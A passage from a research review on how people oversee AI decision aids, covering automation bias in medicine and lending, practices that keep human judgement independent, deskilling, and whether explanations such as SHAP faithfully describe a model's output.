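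Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with the faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the diagnosis each doctor considered most likely, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

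The averages do not show the result for the altered cases separately. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, doctors who were shown the errors must have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered ones, since the average of 62% and 90.5% is roughly 76%. On that assumption, they reached the right diagnosis despite a wrong recommendation in most of the altered cases, but missed it in a large minority.

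The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may have arisen because doctors with altered advice lost the help that the others received, rather than because the errors misled them. A system that is wrong in half of all cases is also much worse than most organisations would knowingly use.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

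Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. This study also compares bad advice with good advice, not with unaided work. The researchers invented the suggestions, and because 30% of the later ones were wrong, the figures do not show how often radiologists would miss errors in practice.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a smaller gap. Clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when a decision tool suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the tool than without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right. So if the officer tells a manager that he felt sure about a refusal, that is weak evidence that he checked it.

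People may notice an error and still not correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. In the loan case, an officer who must write a memo to override a flag, but can accept it with one click, has a similar reason to accept it.

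Some organisations let an AI system handle the cases in which it is confident and send the rest to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested ways to help that person, using 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered incorrectly. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose substantially on the questions it had answered correctly, but not meaningfully on the others. They adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The researchers did not find the same pattern when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer.

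### Whether explanations help

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce over-reliance if they made the advice easy to check. They used mazes, where following a proposed route can be much easier than finding one. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

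In the loan case, a breakdown might show the officer that recent defaults had added 0.3 to the applicant's estimated risk. He cannot easily check that number. If the explanation instead pointed to a missed payment on page 4 of her bank statements, he could check in a few seconds whether the payment was hers. But this would confirm only one of the facts behind the flag, and no explanation can make a forecast as easy to check as a route through a maze.

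On average, explanations made no significant difference in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. The analysis combined explanations that were easy to check with ones that were not, so good and bad effects may have cancelled out. Practice does not necessarily help either. Researchers report in *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* (The Parliament Magazine) that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

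A newer experiment seems more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, a language model, as either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

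| What the radiologists saw | How often the model was right | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| A ranked list of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points, not significant | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

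In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. This gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. Much of the advantage of the radiologists who saw the reasoning could have come from better advice, because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, although this excluded the cases in which the format mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the output was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

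The ranked list had the worst result. It seems to have discouraged doubt, at least about the first diagnosis on it, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. The study counted radiologists as following the model whenever their diagnosis matched the model's, so that count includes some who might have made the same mistake without help.

### Explanations that point to the evidence

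Courts in the United States often decide debt cases in which the defendant never responded. In Los Angeles, a judge may grant a *default judgment* in such a case only if the creditor's papers meet a list of legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that states whether each requirement is met and links each answer to the relevant quotation or table in the case file (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

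In one study, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without an AI assistant. Students who had the assistant took about a quarter less time and, on the average requirement, were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. The assistant helped most with requirements that involved searching many pages for one fact that is slow to find but quick to confirm, such as the date of the last payment.

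Assisted students were more accurate, but they did not always notice more of the creditors' defects. In 18 reviews, the creditor had asked the court for more than its original complaint allowed. Unaided students caught 61% of these defects and assisted students caught 94%. But both groups caught only half of the cases where the papers failed to prove who now owned the debt, and assisted students were slightly worse than unaided ones at noticing an unsupported address. In those two categories, the assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting papers that were in order. The numbers are small, with only six ownership defects.

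The researchers did not test the same recommendations without citations, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from being able to check them. The students also had ten minutes per case, whereas the court's own attorneys have about four.

This kind of help would suit the officer's affordability calculation. An assistant could quote the applicant's net income from her payslip and list each existing repayment with a link to the statement. If it had mistaken an annual bonus for monthly pay, the officer could see the error on the payslip. He would still have to look for debts the assistant had missed, because the links cover only the ones it listed.

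### Reviewers in their normal work

The best-known field study concerns Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong.

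De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared these scores with those the tool should have produced. Staff had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The staff had more information than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the records the tool had used to calculate its score. If a faulty query had missed a family's earlier contact with the authorities, a worker could have found that contact in the records. The county also did not expect staff to follow the score in every case.

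The study shows that staff noticed something was wrong with scores that the tool had not calculated as designed. It does not show whether they would have noticed a score that was calculated as designed but was wrong about the family. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so many of the errors that staff missed may have mattered little.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe research on judges in Maryland, who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but, for violent offences, were more likely to follow those that were too low. Reviewers may therefore catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other. If a bank punished loan officers for bad loans but never for wrong refusals, they might question the tool's approvals more than its flags.

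Overrides can also add unfairness. In research on pretrial release that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention. How closely judges follow a tool can also change over time. In Kentucky, judges at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier practice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An organisation that measured its reviewers only in the first months would have missed this change.

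Evidence from clinicians at work is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot in real medical consultations. The researchers could not reliably tell which doctors' notes came from consultations that used the chatbot. They take this as evidence that the doctors had not copied its conclusions. But the notes would look the same if the doctors had checked its work carefully, ignored it, or agreed with it. The trial also did not insert known errors, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have noticed any.

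Reviewers without AI miss errors too. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles and found that the court had granted every one, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Automation bias cannot explain this, because there was no AI to follow. Attorneys had four minutes for a file that averages 55 pages, so they may not have had time to find the defects. Adding AI output to a job like that does not remove careful human judgement, because the organisation had never left time for it.

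### Staff who say they do not check

Surveys cover a much wider range of work than experiments, including everyday use of general-purpose AI assistants. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), researchers from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and more than half said AI had led them to make mistakes.

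These figures do not show how often staff skip a check, or what they use the output for. An employee who lets an assistant reword an internal email gives the same answer as one who pastes an unchecked claim about "irregular income" into a refusal. People may also be unaware of their mistakes or reluctant to admit them. The survey does suggest that many outputs never reach the kind of reviewer the experiments assume, because the only person who could have checked the output is the one who asked for it.

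### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Vaccaro and colleagues compared a person using AI with whichever of the two did better alone. Qazi and colleagues compared faulty advice with good advice, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions on wrong scores with decisions on correct ones. The same reviewers could do well on De-Arteaga's comparison and badly on Vaccaro's if they caught more errors than chance would explain but wrongly changed enough correct outputs to do worse than the system alone.

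The kind of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias mostly concerns cockpits and medical diagnosis, where somebody could know the right answer at the time. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, such as whether a student will do well or a defendant will reoffend. Every forecasting system makes visible mistakes, and people tend to lose confidence in a system after seeing it fail. According to Medical Economics, aversion is strongest among highly trained experts.

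On this account, the credit officer should tend to distrust the flag because it is a forecast. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. An officer who has two minutes per file and doesn't expect anyone to ask for his reasons has little reason not to accept the flags.

In laboratory studies, errors are also common and other evidence is scarce. In the trials with doctors and radiologists, the researchers made 30% to 50% of the advice wrong, and participants generally had only a short written case or an image. Errors may be much rarer in real work, which gives reviewers less reason to stay alert, but reviewers can also question an applicant, ring an employer or open another file. Laboratory figures could therefore be too pessimistic for one workplace and too optimistic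 for another.

Field studies have a different weakness, because researchers need a way to identify wrong outputs. In Allegheny County they could do so only because a technical fault had left a trace and the county had disclosed the fault. Staff may notice errors of this kind more easily than a model's ordinary misjudgements, so the favourable result may not extend to those misjudgements.

A bank could avoid some of this uncertainty by testing its own officers. It could take old applications whose repayments it has already worked out, attach wrong flags to some, and mix them with the day's files. It would then know how often officers rejected wrong and correct flags when working at their usual speed and with their usual evidence. The test would work for the 40% rule, where the correct answer can be calculated. It would work less well for a rule about the risk of default, because a low-risk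 applicant can still default, so the outcome doesn't show whether the flag was correct.

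## Trials of practices that keep judgement independent

A bank that finds its officers are failing to notice when a flag is wrong could ask them to record a judgement before they see the flag, make the software slower to use, question them about their reasoning, or show them evidence instead of a flag. Researchers have tried some of these practices with AI tools, and others only with older automation or without any automation.

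Most of the trials measure accuracy and how often people follow the AI's output. A practice that leaves accuracy unchanged can still be worth having if it means decision-makers have their own reasons for deciding each case as they do.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI tool's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output and could then revise it.

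The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first followed the tool less. When it flagged a finding, they reported that finding 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the other group. Whether this helped depended on whether the tool was right. For findings on which radiologists normally agree, the results were:

| | Output shown with the X-ray | Provisional diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the tool was right | 96% | 94% |
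| Accuracy when the tool was wrong | 62% | 66% |

With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, recording a diagnosis first lowers accuracy by 2 points when the tool is right and raises it by 4 when the tool is wrong, so the two methods would be equally accurate if the tool were right two-thirds of the time. This tool was right 94% of the time across all findings, which may be why radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first were slightly less accurate overall (90% against 91%). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual times varied so much that the trial could have missed a modest difference.

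People who judge first may stick to their own mistakes instead of the tool's. The radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses. When their diagnosis conflicted with the tool's, they changed it about 5% of the time, although the tool was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool. A bank could ask a colleague to review every case where an officer's first judgement conflicts with the flag, but the trial did not test that.

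A later trial with a language model found less stubbornness. In the preprint *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases based on real patients and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the model from the start. The other group first wrote their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted them into the model, which returned its own diagnoses and commented on where these agreed with the doctor's answers and where they differed.

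The doctors who wrote their answers first scored 75% before they consulted the model and 82% afterwards. Those who used the model from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly different from 82%. But they did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. They also spent 57 seconds less on each case, out of about 11 minutes, but this difference was not significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

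After the doctors who went first saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. They may have been more willing to revise than the radiologists because they received a commentary on their own reasoning, whereas the radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage. The model was also very good, scoring 87% or 90% by itself (the preprint gives both figures), and the researchers did not insert any errors. The trial therefore measures how much going first lowers doctors' scores when the model is good, but provides little evidence of how well the practice protects people from a bad model.

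The model's opinion was not fully independent either. The researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. A bank that wants two separate opinions should give its AI assistant the loan file without the officer's view.

The main benefit for the bank would be the record. Suppose its software hides the flag until the officer has entered a repayment figure and a provisional decision. If he enters 42.5% and "refuse", the bank can later show that he had a reason based on the case before he saw any output. If he enters "approve" and changes his mind after seeing the flag, the bank can show what the flag changed. The software should ask for the figure as well as the decision, because an officer in a hurry could otherwise enter "refuse" for everyone to reveal the flags.

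### Interfaces that force reflection

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt people during a decision to make them think. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, while others had no AI. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, decide before they saw it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

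Participants who used the forcing designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they still sometimes followed one when they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Their dislike matters more in a workplace than in a short experiment. An officer whose bank counts his completed files could spend a 30-second wait reading email. If the software irritates him, he may also press his manager to remove the delay. The experiment measured the effect of forcing during one session, and the effect over months of routine work could be quite different.

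Results with language models are less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a randomised online experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent warning, highlighting of the words about which the model was least certain, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. The implied advice is closest to a forcing function because people had to take the last step themselves. Each intervention reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve *appropriate reliance*, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some settings, people became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

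### Accountability for how people decide

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simple flight simulation with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions. This is good evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias, but the researchers did not compare accountability for reasoning with accountability for results.

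*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the psychological research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reach a decision than in a particular result, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People who learn the audience's views tend to move towards them, and people who find out only after deciding that they must explain themselves tend to defend what they did.

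A customer complaint therefore comes too late to improve the officer's thinking. A manager known to dislike defaults may only teach him to refuse more people. A bank could come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions if it announced in advance that someone outside the lending team would pick files at random and question officers about how they reached their decisions.

More recent research suggests that organisations should keep judging results. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who were held accountable for their accuracy made better predictions than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. Those held accountable for their method were better at sharing what they knew.

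The forecasters eventually learned whether they had been right. But a bank never learns whether it was right about the applicants it refused, and a consultancy never learns whether it was right about a factory that its client closed on its advice. Reviewers can assess those judgements only by asking how they were made. None of these three studies involved a modern AI assistant.

### Written reasons

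Writing down reasons can improve a decision. In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents*, Mamede and colleagues (2010) asked 36 trainee doctors to diagnose written cases quickly, then return to some of them and work through the findings for and against each possible diagnosis. The trainees' accuracy improved, although the second look and extra time may have contributed. The experiment did not involve AI, so it does not show whether the exercise would help someone who had already seen an AI recommendation.

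Critics object that written reasons may be rationalisations. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

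An officer who writes "repayments are too high" after seeing the flag may likewise be sincere but wrong about why he refused. A colleague can still check the claim against the payslips, and if it is true, it supports the refusal even if it was not why he refused. Reasons he wrote before seeing the flag have the further advantage that they cannot be a rationalisation of it, though they could still rationalise a dislike of the applicant.

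A bank that wants written reasons should require them whether the officer accepts or overrides a flag. But if the officer can have an AI assistant write them, a complete file is no longer evidence that anyone thought about the case. Everett and colleagues asked doctors in both groups to write down evidence for and against each diagnosis, so their trial cannot show the effect of writing it down.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

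Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed *evaluative AI* in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The decision-maker chooses a hypothesis, such as "this applicant will default", and the system returns evidence for and against it. The system may also suggest hypotheses or rule out unlikely ones, but it does not have to make a recommendation. People should then rely on the evidence, which they can examine, and keep control over which options they explore.

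Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using *weight of evidence*. This is the logarithm of the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. In the earlier lending example, a letter about missed payments tripled the odds of default, so its weight is ln 3, or about 1.1. The absence of a letter is slight evidence against default, with a weight of about −0.25, because 70% of defaulters and 90% of others have no letter on file.

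The weights can be added. The odds of default start at 1 to 9, which has a natural logarithm of about −2.2. Adding 1.1 for the letter gives −1.1, or odds of 1 to 3, the same 25% chance of default as before. Adding weights can count the same evidence twice, just as multiplying odds can, but the officer would at least see that a particular letter had produced most of the total and could open it.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who saw evidence for and against decided more accurately than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They also relied less on the system, but they were somewhat more likely than people who saw a recommendation to ignore it when it could have helped.

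*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no such improvement. Participants who received evidence made no better decisions and took longer, and many engaged with the evidence only superficially. The researchers still consider the idea promising and suggest testing it with specialists working in their own field, on decisions with more at stake.

These results leave it unclear whether evidence works better than advice, and the form of the evidence may matter. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes another experiment with language models, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while answers with cited sources were associated with less over-reliance. But if an assistant quotes the letter and leaves out the applicant's reply that the debt was her brother's, the officer will check a genuine document without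 learning that the applicant denied owing the debt.

### Planted errors

A bank can use planted errors to test its officers, and might also use them to keep officers alert. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and afterwards telling screeners that the weapons were not real.

Rare problems are easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors in the material people check makes errors more common, which could counteract this effect.

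The closest test with automated advice is a small experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), reported in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, in which 24 people managed a simulated control system using an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Because the failures came in training, the experiment is only indirect evidence for planting errors in everyday work.

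Qazi and colleagues inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice, but they did not test whether doctors who regularly encounter planted errors get better at catching real ones, which is what a bank would want to know.

The bank must remove each planted wrong flag before it affects an applicant, and it should tell staff that it plants errors, but not where. Planting too many could make officers distrust correct flags, but the bank needs enough of them to measure each officer's detection rate. If an officer receives two planted flags a day for 20 working days and catches 24 of the 40, his estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%.

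### Whether people can still decide without the tool

All these practices assume that the decision-maker can judge the case unaided. The best-known evidence that regular use of AI might weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the tool's introduction. Before it, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage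 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648.

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who had never used the tool, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. The later patients were slightly younger. Poland had also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not adjust for workload. It was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, where part of it may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

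In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats before-and-after comparisons of this kind as signals for further research.

If the effect is real, a trial that compares results with AI against the unaided results of doctors who use it on other days could overstate what a hospital gains by buying the tool. After the tool's introduction, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, a difference of about 3 points. But before they had the tool, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients, about 3 points more than they later found with AI, although that difference was not statistically significant.

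In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits seem sensible, since a fall in unaided skill can otherwise go unnoticed. The case for practice is weaker, because the Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after its introduction. If they lost skill, ordinary work without the tool did not prevent it.

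A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
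| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The Norwegian and Polish results could both be correct, because Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided performance after removing the tool, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Any loss might disappear once the tool is gone. The Norwegian estimate is also imprecise, since the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of roughly 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

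Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues. In that study, detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

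Colonoscopy mainly requires people to keep looking carefully at a moving image. A loan officer is unlikely to forget how to add up repayments, but he might lose the habit of noticing that a payslip looks odd. Recording his own judgement first would give him practice on every file. No one has tested whether that would preserve his skill, and the Polish result is a reason not to assume it would.

### How strong the evidence is

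The table ranks the practices by how strong the evidence is that they make people less dependent on AI output. The order of the middle rows is debatable because the studies differ so much in age and method.

| Rank | Practice | Evidence | Where researchers tested it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recording a judgement first | Trials with radiologists and doctors, with mixed effects on accuracy | Experiments with professionals on past cases | People may ignore good advice |
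| 2 | Interfaces that force reflection | Less over-reliance, but weaker results with language models | Online experiments | Users dislike the most effective designs |
| 3 | Accountability announced in advance | Fewer automation errors, and a large body of psychological research | Laboratories and a forecasting tournament | Judging method alone can make forecasts less accurate |
| 4 | Evidence for and against | One favourable set of experiments and one unfavourable experiment | Experiments only | People may skim the evidence |
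| 5 | Planted errors | One small training experiment, and indirect evidence from visual searches | Laboratories, though airports use the method routinely | Little information about each reviewer |
| 6 | Written reasons alone | Better diagnoses in an experiment without AI | Laboratories | Reasons may be rationalisations |

None of these trials followed staff who used the practice with an AI tool to make real decisions about people. A bank could run such a trial by randomly choosing the files in which the flag stays hidden until the officer has entered his own figure. It could then compare how long officers take, how often they change their minds, and how many of their repayment calculations are correct.

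## Tests of whether a model's explanation is faithful

Software can produce reasons for a decision immediately, while an officer needs time to write them. A scoring tool can list the inputs that raised an applicant's estimated risk, and an AI assistant can set out the steps behind its recommendation. Before a bank files such an explanation as its reason for refusing a loan, it needs to know whether the explanation is faithful to what produced the output. Even a faithful explanation may contain a poor reason for the refusal.

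### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP, the method used in the earlier breakdown of a credit score, is the best-known form of *feature attribution*. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort among the people who took part. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) suggests using SHAP figures to tell applicants why a lender turned them down.

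In words, the method adds the inputs one at a time, notes how far each one moves the estimate, and averages those movements over every possible order. In symbols, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that excludes i. v(S) is the estimate based on that group alone, so the second bracket is the change in the estimate when i is added to the group. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

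Suppose the tool estimates the chance of default at 10% for an average applicant and 31% for the woman in the loan case. She differs from the average applicant in three inputs: irregular income, existing debt and postcode. The method leaves out an input by replacing her value with the average applicant's.

| Inputs taken from her application | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
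| Income | 16% |
| Debt | 15% |
| Postcode | 14% |
| Income and debt | 27% |
| Income and postcode | 20% |
| Debt and postcode | 19% |
| All three | 31% |

Irregular income adds 6 points if it comes before debt and 12 if it comes after, because the two together add more than the sum of their separate effects. Each happens in half of the orders, so irregular income's share is the average, 9 points. Debt adds either 5 points or 11, so its share is 8. Postcode always adds 4. The three shares account for the whole 21-point rise from 10% to 31%. A tool with 30 inputs would have more than a billion groups of inputs, so software often estimates the shares instead of calculating them exactly.

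A faithful explanation of the 31% estimate has to include the postcode, but the postcode may not be an acceptable reason for refusing her. It reflects how people living near her repaid their loans rather than how she handles money, and in many cities it is closely related to ethnicity. She could dispute a letter that cited missed payments, but not her address, which is correct. Without the postcode, her estimate would be 27%, still above the bank's 20% limit. At a bank with a 30% limit, including the postcode would change the decision from approval to refusal.

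Deleting the postcode from the bank's letter would make the letter easier to defend but less faithful. To stop relying on the postcode, the bank would have to remove it from the tool and check that no other input carried the same information.

The 9 points for irregular income need checking too. If the tool misclassified a yearly bonus as irregular pay, the breakdown correctly describes how the tool calculated the points, even though the calculation used a false fact.

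### What would have changed the result

Researchers often call comparative explanations, like the earlier one about a smaller loan, *counterfactual explanations*. The table shows that with an average applicant's debts her estimate would be 11 points lower, at 20%, which is within the limit. The bank could therefore tell her that she would have got the loan if her debts had been average. The breakdown seems to imply that her estimate would fall by only 8 points, to 23%, and that the bank would still refuse her. But Shapley shares are averages over many combinations of inputs, so they do not predict what happens when one input changes and the rest stay the same.

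Anyone with access to the tool can easily test this kind of explanation by entering the changed application and checking whether the output changes.

The counterfactual explanation is also selective. With a regular income and her present debts, the applicant's estimate would be 19%, so the bank has at least two true counterfactuals and can choose which to send. Neither includes her postcode. At the bank with the 30% limit, a different postcode alone would have changed the decision. A counterfactual could have shown this, as one did for the Finnish applicant who learned that his sex had counted against him.

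A counterfactual applies only to the current version of the tool. If an applicant the bank refused spends two years paying off her debts and the supplier retrains the tool in the meantime, the bank might refuse her again.

### Methods that disagree

Different attribution methods can explain the same output differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had met such disagreements in their daily work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. The median correlation between the methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship), even though people widely treat these methods as interchangeable.

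LIME, a common alternative to SHAP, runs many slightly altered copies of an application through the model and fits a simpler model to the results. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared the two methods on credit-risk models. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' lists of the ten most important overall, but LIME's top input, whether the borrower owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because it would create a third ranking that neither method had produced.

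*XALIGN* (2026) found a similar problem with age, an input that lenders may need to avoid. Three explanation methods agreed about the effects of a loan's size and duration. Two of them also showed age pushing the output one way for the youngest applicants and the other way for several older groups. The third showed the same effect for the youngest but almost none for the others. A bank's choice of method could therefore determine whether it told an older applicant that her age had counted.

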